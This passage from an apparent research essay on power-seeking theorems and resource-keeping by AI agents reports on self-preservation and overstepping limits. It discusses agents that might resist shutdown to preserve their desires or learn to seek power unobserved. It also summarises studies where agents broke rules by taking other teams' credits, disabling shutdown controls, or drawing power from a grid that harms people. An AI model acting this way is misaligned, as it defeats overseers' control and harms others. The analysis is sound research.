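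The result is weaker when one set of options includes the other only after outcomes are relabelled. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives A with probability 1/2, B with 1/3 and C with 1/6. Going down gives a choice of two lotteries: one swaps the probabilities of A and B, and the other raises B's probability to 2/3. Going down therefore offers more power in the sense of permuted inclusion. But agents go up if they prefer A to B and down if they prefer B to A, and the two preferences are equally likely. The additional lottery doesn't change this, because it helps only agents that would have gone down anyway.

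### What agents would pay for more power

Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, then power is valuable by definition. Cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, but nobody expects superintelligent machines to collect them. Tarsney replies that his results also bear on what agents will give up. If a position has more power in the sense of interiority, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

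The size of the gain depends on the agent's goals. In the processor example, the gain in expected utility is a tenth of the difference between the agent's favourite outcome and the average of the other two. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 gains 0.075, while one that values them at 1, 0.9 and 0.8 gains only 0.015. So however low the price, some possible agents would gain too little to pay it.

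Suppose the three utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. All agents would hold the processor time if they had to give up nothing for it. If they had to give up 0.01 in utility, 95 per cent would hold it. The share falls to 81 per cent at 0.02 and 25 per cent at 0.05.

Now suppose that holding the processor time costs 0.01 and buying it costs another 0.04. Only 25 per cent of agents without it would buy it, but 95 per cent of those that already have it and cannot sell it would keep it. If they could sell it for 0.04, only 25 per cent would keep it, because keeping it would mean forgoing that payment. The difference between acquiring and keeping arises because buyers must pay a price that owners cannot recover by selling.

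### Choices that power cannot rank

Tarsney says that most if not all choices involve trade-offs, so inclusion and interiority will rarely if ever rank an agent's real options. He also proves that no ranking of every pair of positions can correctly predict, for every distribution of goals that meets his conditions, which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

His proof compares two kinds of control over ten possible outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it triple the odds of any single outcome, giving that outcome a probability of 1/4 and each of the rest 1/12. An agent that is easy to please might value nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It gets 1 from the first branch and 11/12 from the second. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, gets 1/9 from the first branch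 and 1/4 from the second. Which branch more agents prefer depends on how common each type is, and we cannot infer that from ignorance about goals. The POWER measure gives every state a number, but only relative to a particular distribution of goals.

An agent might be able to exchange a backup system for more processor time. An agent that mainly wants to avoid one disaster keeps the backup, while one that mainly wants one success makes the exchange. Both want more control over the future, but only the second acquires more computing power.

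Near-absolute power is an exception. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome for certain, so it could choose any possible lottery over outcomes, and no other position would let it do better. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because the expected utility an agent can achieve changes gradually as the set of available lotteries changes. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it had very serious drawbacks. Among many competing agents, seeking power is risky and rules out some desirable outcomes, so he thinks convergence may predict relatively little there.

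A single computing allocation does not bring near-absolute power. An agent might collect many allocations as steps towards such power, but then what it gives up at each step and the chance of failure matter. Tarsney leaves open how many agents would seek power when success was unlikely and failure would leave them much worse off.

### When keeping or waiting has more options

We can apply inclusion to the computing agent without any probabilities. Suppose for now that holding an allocation is free and the agent can always throw credits away. If the agent keeps its allocation this week, next week it can use the allocation or sell it for 50 credits. If it sells today, next week it can have the 50 credits, or have the allocation again but with 20 fewer credits than if it had kept it. Keeping the allocation makes both of those outcomes possible, because the agent could throw away 20 credits,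 and it also lets the agent have the allocation without losing them.

If an agent with 50 credits and no allocation waits until next week, it can then either keep the credits or buy an allocation. If it buys today, next week it can either keep the allocation or return it for a refund of 30 credits. Waiting gives it better options because it can still get the allocation, and the alternative is 50 credits instead of 30. The same preference for options therefore leads an agent that already has an allocation to keep it, and an agent without one not to buy it.

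| Choice | Which has more options |
|---|---|
| Keep or discard something that costs nothing to hold | Keeping |
| Take or refuse a free gain, with free holding and disposal | Taking |
| Keep or sell, if holding is free and next week's price is the same | Keeping |
| Keep or sell, if holding costs 5 credits | Neither |
| Buy or wait, if next week's price is the same | Waiting |
| Buy or wait, if nobody will sell next week | Neither |

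Once holding costs 5 credits, an agent that keeps its allocation and sells it next week ends up with 45 credits and can no longer end up with 50. Keeping the allocation is still better, but only because of the odds of a second job and the size of the fee. An agent that waits still has more options than one that buys.

The formal case for keeping resources is stronger than the case for acquiring them, but only because agents usually have to give something up to acquire them. The case for acquiring a resource that is free to take is as strong as the case for keeping one that is free to hold. Free gains are less common, while agents constantly have to decide whether to keep resources they gave something up for earlier.

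### Desires chosen at random

Inclusion also requires that an agent that keeps an allocation and sells it later can reach the same outcome as one that sells today. Gallow allows the agent to care about when it sells. He imagines a superintelligent agent with desires about complete histories of the world, which include its own choices. How well each history satisfies the agent is random and independent of the other histories, with a distribution that is symmetric around the same average for every history.

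In a one-off choice between two acts, such as keeping or discarding an allocation, or buying or not buying one, this agent is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow therefore finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. He finds three other biases when there are more than two acts or when the agent will choose again later.

The first bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act that could lead to many histories is worth their average, which is less often extreme than the value of a single certain result. The best of several acts tends to have an extreme value, so acts with certain results are more likely to be best. Suppose two acts have certain results and a third leads to any of four histories with equal probability. If the strength of desire for each history is drawn from the same bell curve, the third act is best 28 per cent of the time and each of the others 36 per cent.

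This bias does not clearly favour resources. Gallow argues that better technology or cognition may make the future less predictable, partly because the agent cannot foresee what it will choose after the improvement. Keeping a resource can also be less predictable than selling it, since an allocation may turn out to be useful or useless, while the 50 credits from selling it are certain.

A second bias favours preserving desires. An agent that keeps its present desires will later choose whichever of two results it now prefers, but if it adopts new desires that always favour the first result, it will get that result whether or not it now prefers it. If the agent's present desires for each history have the same distribution, keeping them is the better choice two times in three. Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of convergent means. It might lead an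 agent to resist shutdown if people planned to change its desires, but it gives the agent no direct reason to want a second processor.

The third bias Gallow describes is towards acts that allow more choices later. He imagines a game that offers a different prize each day and ends when the agent takes one. With ten prizes, the first is the best only one time in ten, so nine times in ten the bias leads the agent to leave it and wait.

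An option can also allow more choices without guaranteeing them. In another of Gallow's games, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Most of the possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent that commits to one plan at the start will probably play. Such an agent might also stake its allocation on a gamble that would allow further trades if it won.

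### More choices against less chance

The first and third biases can conflict. Suppose one branch offers two results and another offers three. If all five are certain, the best one is on the second branch 60 per cent of the time. If each of the three is instead a lottery over so many histories that its average value hardly changes from one set of desires to another, the first branch is better about 75 per cent of the time, because at least one of its two results will usually be better than average.

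Acquiring a general-purpose resource can create this conflict because it makes more plans possible, but their results may be harder to predict. When discussing a draft of the paper, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a realistic case.

A critic in that discussion argued that he should have asked instead how many of the best plans begin in the same way. Many of them may share a first step even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be better. The critic imagined an agent with a million steps in which to change the world. It can make small edits throughout, or use the first step to improve its technology and then make edits ten times as large. Neither bias applies, because nothing is left to chance and the number of available actions stays the same, but nearly all the best plans could still begin by improving technology.

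The critic is right that equal odds between pairs of plans do not rule this out, but the example also depends on the assumption that similar results have similar value. If the agent's desires for different results are independent, three distant results are no more likely to include the best one than three nearby results. If similar results do have similar value, the three nearby ones may count as little more than one result, and the best result is then among the distant ones up to three-quarters of the time.

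Other commenters also rejected the independence assumption, because real agents probably value similar worlds similarly. If they do, an agent has more reason to acquire resources that let it reach new kinds of outcomes, but less reason to acquire more of what it already has, since that mostly adds outcomes similar to those it can already reach.

### From useful to pursued

An agent may not try to get a resource that would help it. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail if it stopped to gather resources. Some people have told him that gathering resources would have few downsides for a superintelligence. He replies that a downside is something the agent does not want, so this claim already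 assumes something about its desires.

Thorstad distinguishes the claim that certain things would help agents achieve many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue those things. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The further claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently needs an even stronger argument. Despite such doubts, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's reply to their own critics still lists instrumental convergence among the main challenges to aligning AI systems with human values.

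Thorstad's distinction matters less for keeping resources than for acquiring them. An agent can keep a leftover allocation without spending time, taking a risk or breaking a rule. A slight expectation that the allocation will be useful can therefore be enough reason to keep it, unless another of the agent's goals favours releasing it. But if the allocation's owner asks for it back, keeping it means refusing a request, and the agent's other values matter as much as they do in the bank example.

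### Dreamland and the counting of states

The theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that acts leading to larger sets of possible futures tend to be optimal. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside it, the agent can move between any two states, but the states differ only in some internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal.

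Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two answers. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, they must also accept that designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they say that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much the same, they can no longer argue from the number of states alone.

The better reply is to accept the second answer and count only differences that matter to the goals an agent might have. An agent that stays active can affect many things outside itself, and more goals plausibly depend on those than on which sheep it is counting. Defenders of the theorem have answered a similar worry by saying that the count is objective once we fix how an agent represents states and actions. A critic responded that if we have to run the agent to discover those representations, we cannot use the theorem as an advance warning. Either way,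 the prediction depends on facts about the agent that the theorem does not supply.

The same problem arises when we count resources. An agent with a hundred identical allocations has a hundred times as many actions as an agent with one, because it can choose which one to use for a job. But if the job needs only one allocation, which one it uses doesn't matter for any ordinary goal. The extra options matter only if the agent might need several allocations at once or might lose some. Beyond that point, the number of options is no reason to accumulate more, nor is it a reason to release the surplus if holding it has no downside.

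### Permuted goals and actual agents

Thorstad's most general objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. In his example, he values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three-quarters of the ways to rearrange these values among the four acts make a crime the best choice. That does not make him more likely to commit one, because his values were shaped by his upbringing and capacity for moral learning rather than assigned at random.

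The earlier and longer version, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. The theorems show at most that designers should use some judgement, but we want to know what will happen when they do.

One reply, which Tarsney accepts, is that the count describes an observer's ignorance, not how agents get their goals. He says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI agents will be anything like random. On this view, the count is a starting point that should change with evidence about training. But Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

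Krakovna and Kramar's approach answers more of the objection by rearranging only the rewards that training leaves undetermined. Thorstad, however, expects capable systems to apply what they have learned to new situations more reliably. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons. But an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent that controls resources.

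*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the most direct reply, which does not depend on counting goals. It argues that power-seeking often leads to useful results, so training may reward it. If designers penalise the power-seeking they notice, the system might learn to seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching. Unlike the theorems, this argument describes a process that could produce such behaviour.

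A system could learn different habits for acquiring resources and for keeping them, depending on what its training penalises. If training tasks penalise acquiring new processors but never holding idle ones, the system could learn to acquire few and release none. If the tasks penalise both, it could learn to return the processors it doesn't use. Penalties for acquiring resources might also fail to change a habit of keeping them, because a system can end up with a leftover allocation without doing anything that a designer would think to penalise.

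### Rivals and commitments

One agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the order. When processor time is scarce, however, an agent that holds an idle allocation keeps others from using it, and they may react.

If there is even a one-in-a-hundred chance that the company will respond to an idle allocation by cutting the next one, keeping the allocation carries a risk that discarding it does not. The first set of lotteries then no longer contains the second. Most agents might still keep the allocation, but how many do so depends on how much they would mind the cut. Taking resources from others will usually provoke a stronger reaction. When a commenter suggested that an agent that dislikes chance would want to eliminate its rivals,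 Gallow replied that the plan's success could depend on how the rivals responded, which might be hard to predict.

Commitments cause a different problem, because an agent can sometimes gain by having fewer options. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent wants only paperclips and faces a predictor that is never wrong. The predictor has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would hand over 1 at the end, and nothing otherwise. Before deciding whether to hand over that paperclip, the agent can give up 90 to avoid learning the prediction.

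If the agent learns the prediction, it will have no reason to hand over the last paperclip. The predictor will have foreseen this, so the agent ends up with nothing. If the agent gives up paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, and treats its own choice as evidence of what was predicted, it will hand over the last paperclip and end up with 9. If it could bind itself at the start to hand over that paperclip, it would end up with 99, which is 90 more than if it stayed ignorant but free to change its mind.

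Similarly, a buyer might offer the computing agent 75 credits for its allocation on condition that it gives up the right to buy another next week. Keeping the allocation is worth 70 credits to the agent, so it should accept, even though it gives up both the resource and the chance to replace it.

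## Tests of keeping and giving up in AI systems

Most studies of how AI models value things measure either what a model would pay or what it would accept, but not both. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) inferred how much models acting as travel assistants would pay on a user's behalf. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), six models decided whether to accept money for inconveniences such as waiting or pain. For pain at half the tolerance threshold, four of the models began to accept at between €1 and €5, while GPT-4o began at almost €150. Testing whether a model is more reluctant to give something up than to acquire it requires both prices for the same thing.

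### Buying and selling the same mug

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked the same models for selling and buying prices for ordinary items such as a mug, a notebook and an umbrella. The model was asked for the lowest price it would accept for an item it had just received, or the highest price it would pay for an item it did not own. Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reasons in writing before it answers, gave an average selling price of $5.17 and an average buying price of $7.89. The other models tested also gave higher buying prices than selling prices, the reverse of the usual result for people.

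Taken literally, these prices would let a trader sell Qwen3-4B an item for $7.89, buy it back for $5.17 and repeat the trade. An agent that can cheaply reverse its trades may sensibly set a higher price for buying than for selling, but the questions included no right of return. They were also hypothetical, and the model answered each one separately, so the prices may only be the model's predictions of what a reasonable buyer or seller would say.

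Tak and his co-authors considered whether the model's low selling price came from an assumption that a seller wants to get rid of the item. When the prompt stated this assumption, the selling price was $3.84. When the prompt described the item as a gift that someone else wanted to buy, the price was $4.13. Both are well below the buying price, so the assumption cannot explain the whole reversal. The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to quote fair prices instead of bargaining.

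The result is little evidence about hedging, because the questions gave the model no uncertain future use for the item, no new information to wait for and no later chance to trade. Loss aversion also would not be expected to produce the human gap in Qwen3-4B, since the model weighed gains and losses about equally in a separate test. A swap would avoid the problem of fair prices. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) describes such a test, in which a model receives one of two items and is then asked whether it would like to exchange it for the other.

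### Money and effort already spent

Sunk-cost experiments test only giving up, and their results depend on how researchers measure the effect. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120B showed no effect in nine of twelve versions of a test and a difference of at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three.

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev rejected further investment in a poor project in all 2,000 answers. But when the scenario mentioned earlier spending, the probability it gave to investing rose from 1 per cent to 6 or 7 per cent in the original test, and from zero to about 9 per cent in an adapted version. A yes-or-no question can therefore miss an influence that might show up in a price.

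The same researchers found that Jev answered a famous probability puzzle correctly in all 500 attempts but got an adapted version wrong in all 500. Testing a model with coffee mugs may likewise measure its familiarity with the published mug experiments.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) examines what agents do after wasted effort. Each agent had to answer a question by searching a small collection of invented documents. Some agents began with a record of ten unproductive steps, and others with a neutral record of the same shape and length. Xiao and Yu then checked whether the agent switched to a productive line of search.

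After the neutral record, eight of the nine models switched every time. The unproductive record reduced switching by 15 percentage points in Claude Opus 5, 8 in Claude Sonnet 5, 5 in GPT-5.6 Sol and 63.5 in Qwen3-Next, but had no effect on MiniMax M2.5. Describing the earlier work as someone else's made no detectable difference. If the models had been reluctant to abandon their own work, this description should have increased switching. A simpler explanation is that a long record of one kind of search prompts a model to continue with it.

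Evidence from a simulated market fits the sunk-cost mistake better than hedging. The AI agents in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) showed the disposition effect, a tendency to sell assets that have gained value since purchase and keep those that have lost it. The asset's fundamental value was constant and public, yet the effect remained after the researchers controlled for the agents' own price forecasts. A hedging agent would ignore the purchase price. But the agents also sold less when they expected the price to rise, so they were partly looking ahead.

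Status quo bias is harder to test. *CogBias* (2026) includes it in a benchmark and describes scenarios with switching costs as templates for testing it. But staying may be the right choice when there are switching costs, so researchers need to work out the best choice before they count staying as a bias.

Models may also imitate human preferences. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), some models chose a safe option because it paid in a currency that people preferred. The human preference was followed in 37.5 per cent of runs when this choice cost nothing, and this tendency weakened as the cost rose. A model could copy the endowment effect in the same way, without being attached to what it holds.

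### Agents that can take, keep or transfer resources

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven realistic office tasks on simulated computer systems. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, and in most versions the shortcut broke the rules. In two tasks, the shortcut gained a resource by moving credits from another team's budget or using an account with a higher quota. In two others, the shortcut kept a resource by disabling the controls that would end a training run or shut down a virtual machine.

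The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models took it in 17 per cent of their runs, accounting for 57 of the 86 cases, while the other eight models took it in about 2 per cent. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points.

These totals combine gaining and keeping, so they do not show which is more common. In both kinds of task, the agent already knows what the resource is for. One version comes closer to testing for hedging, because the rules permit the shortcut but it does not help with the task. An agent that took the resource anyway might have wanted it for later, or it might have misread the permission as a suggestion.

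*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) describes a test in which agents can share power and give it away. Four copies of the same model try to survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. An agent can draw up to 5 units per turn from a shared battery. It can also take 10 units from a grid that supplies hospitals and homes, although its instructions forbid this and warn that it harms people. Agents that meet at a discussion table can transfer power to each other. In the condition with the least power, everyone can survive if each agent draws 2.5 units from the battery. In the other two conditions, each agent starts with enough power for all 13 turns.

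Across the study's 11 models and 570 runs, agents made almost no transfers. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever used the grid. The four copies of Qwen-2.5-72B used it an average of 31.3 times per run when power was scarce and 19.7 times when power was plentiful.

This is weak evidence about hedging because the agents' stated goal is to survive. They know how much power they will need, and an agent that runs out is permanently eliminated, so they have reason to refuse to give power away even if they have nothing to learn about what it is worth.

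The agents' behaviour with plentiful power is harder to explain as hedging. They used the grid an average of 19.7 times, which brings in 197 units, although four agents need only 52 units for the whole run and power has no use in the simulation after the last turn. The surplus does not show a fixed drive to accumulate either, because the average fell to 1.8 when Mohammadi and Yavari added moral and emotional instructions to the prompt. The lack of transfers may have a simple cause, since agents had to spend turns meeting and gained nothing for themselves by giving.

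### Errors that differ from run to run

A model might keep too much because of a steady tendency, or because it makes different mistakes on different occasions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent a model's errors are by giving it the same task many times, usually at least 30. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its answers spread around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

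The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which might have explained this, so they also compared different answers to the same question. Errors were again less consistent when the model reasoned for longer than its median time, although accuracy was similar.

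The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. In models trained to imitate a procedure for finding the minimum of a function, bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. Averaging several answers also reduces variance, but an agent that acts in the world often cannot go back and try again.

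Critics objected that this measure does not capture incoherence in the ordinary sense. It rates a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer as perfectly coherent, and a very capable model whose few remaining errors are mostly random as highly incoherent. Playing some games well even requires varying moves on purpose. The critics also said that the paper overstated the effect of model size and provided little evidence about systems far more capable than those tested.

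One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues refer to "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They stand by the finding about long reasoning, which they consider their most robust. Another of the researchers replied that if a model's errors are mostly random, it is less likely to pursue the same wrong goal from one run to the next. But the critics are right about the name, because splitting errors into bias and variance does not test whether a model's preferences contradict each other.

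A model whose errors vary can still have a steady tendency to keep resources. Suppose the right action after every job is to release the leftover allocation, and a model wrongly keeps it 5 per cent of the time. If releasing counts as 0 and keeping as 1, the model's error-incoherence, the share of its error that is variance, is 95 per cent. Yet after 1,000 jobs it has about 50 allocations it does not need, unless something later makes it release them. A model that wrongly keeps 90 per cent of its allocations has an error-incoherence of only 10 per cent. In a yes-or-no task, rare mistakes always look incoherent by this measure, even if they all increase the model's holdings.

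Variable errors don't show such a tendency either. A model might release allocations it needs as often as it keeps ones it doesn't, in which case we wouldn't expect its holdings to grow. Researchers using the measure must also decide in advance what the right answer is. In the original computing example, the right answer is to keep the allocation.

### An experiment to separate hedging from error

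No published study has measured both willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) in the same model while varying its future need, its right to buy back, the carrying cost and the chance to learn. The computing example could provide such a test. A model runs jobs for a simulated company and tries to finish with as many credits as possible. It starts half the runs with an allocation and the other half with 50 extra credits instead. It then gets one offer to sell or buy the allocation today, at a price that varies between runs. The price at which it accepts half the time is its WTA when selling and its WTP when buying.

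Only the final number of credits counts, so patience is not a factor. This matters because Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B required less compensation for longer delays, the opposite of what ordinary impatience would produce.

The table lists the prices, in credits, that a hedging agent should name. Except where the table lists other values, the agent has a 50% chance of a job worth 100, holding costs 5, next week's price is 50, and undoing a trade costs 20.

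| What the researchers change | WTP | WTA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | 55 |
| Using the allocation is certain to be worth 50 | 45 | 45 |
| News about the job comes only after trading has ended | 45 | 45 |
| Sellers can buy back next week without the fee | 35 | 45 |
| Holding costs 15 | 25 | 45 |

If the model is attached to what it owns, its selling price should stay above its buying price in the second and third rows, where a hedging agent would gain nothing by waiting. The fourth row is a less decisive test, as was the buy-back guarantee at the sports-card show.

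To test for incomplete preferences, the researchers could say only that the chance of a job is between 30 and 70 per cent, and that no news will come before trading ends. An agent that leaves the status quo only when every estimate in that range favours the change would buy only below 25 and sell only above 65. A hedging agent that settled on 50 per cent would still give 45 as both its buying and selling price. This version is worth including because most of the models Tak and his co-authors tested strongly preferred gambles with known odds to gambles with unknown ones.

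Testing for the sunk-cost mistake would require another comparison, between owners who paid for their allocation and owners who received it free, with both groups facing the same future fees. Only this mistake should make the owners who paid ask for more to give it up.

Researchers could detect neglect by varying what happens if the model does nothing. In some runs, the model would keep the allocation until it released it. In others, the allocation would lapse unless the model renewed it, and renewal would be free. A neglectful model would keep the allocation in the first case and lose it in the second, while a hedging model would renew it whenever keeping it was worthwhile.

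Random error should scatter the model's prices without reliably shifting them from row to row. The researchers could report the average price separately from the spread by repeating each version many times, as Hägele and colleagues did. A model might answer erratically and still lower its average selling price from 55 to 45 when it gains the right to buy back without a fee. That would be evidence of hedging as well as noise, especially if the gap also closed in the second and third rows.

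Researchers could check whether a model is imitating people by running the test with both coffee mugs and an unfamiliar resource. A model that copies people should show the human gap between acquiring and giving up more strongly with mugs than with the unfamiliar resource, and less strongly when it would lose more by refusing a good offer.

A capable model that sees all these numbers might simply do the arithmetic. That would show that it can hedge when someone sets out the problem, but not that it does so in ordinary work. In a second version, the model would have to estimate the chance of another job from a log of past jobs, and nobody would ask it about the allocation. It could sell the allocation, return it or leave it alone while working on other tasks. Over a long series of jobs that sometimes finish early, the researchers could count what it buys, what it releases and how much it holds.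 If jobs then stopped appearing in the log and the model still kept everything, hedging would no longer explain its behaviour.
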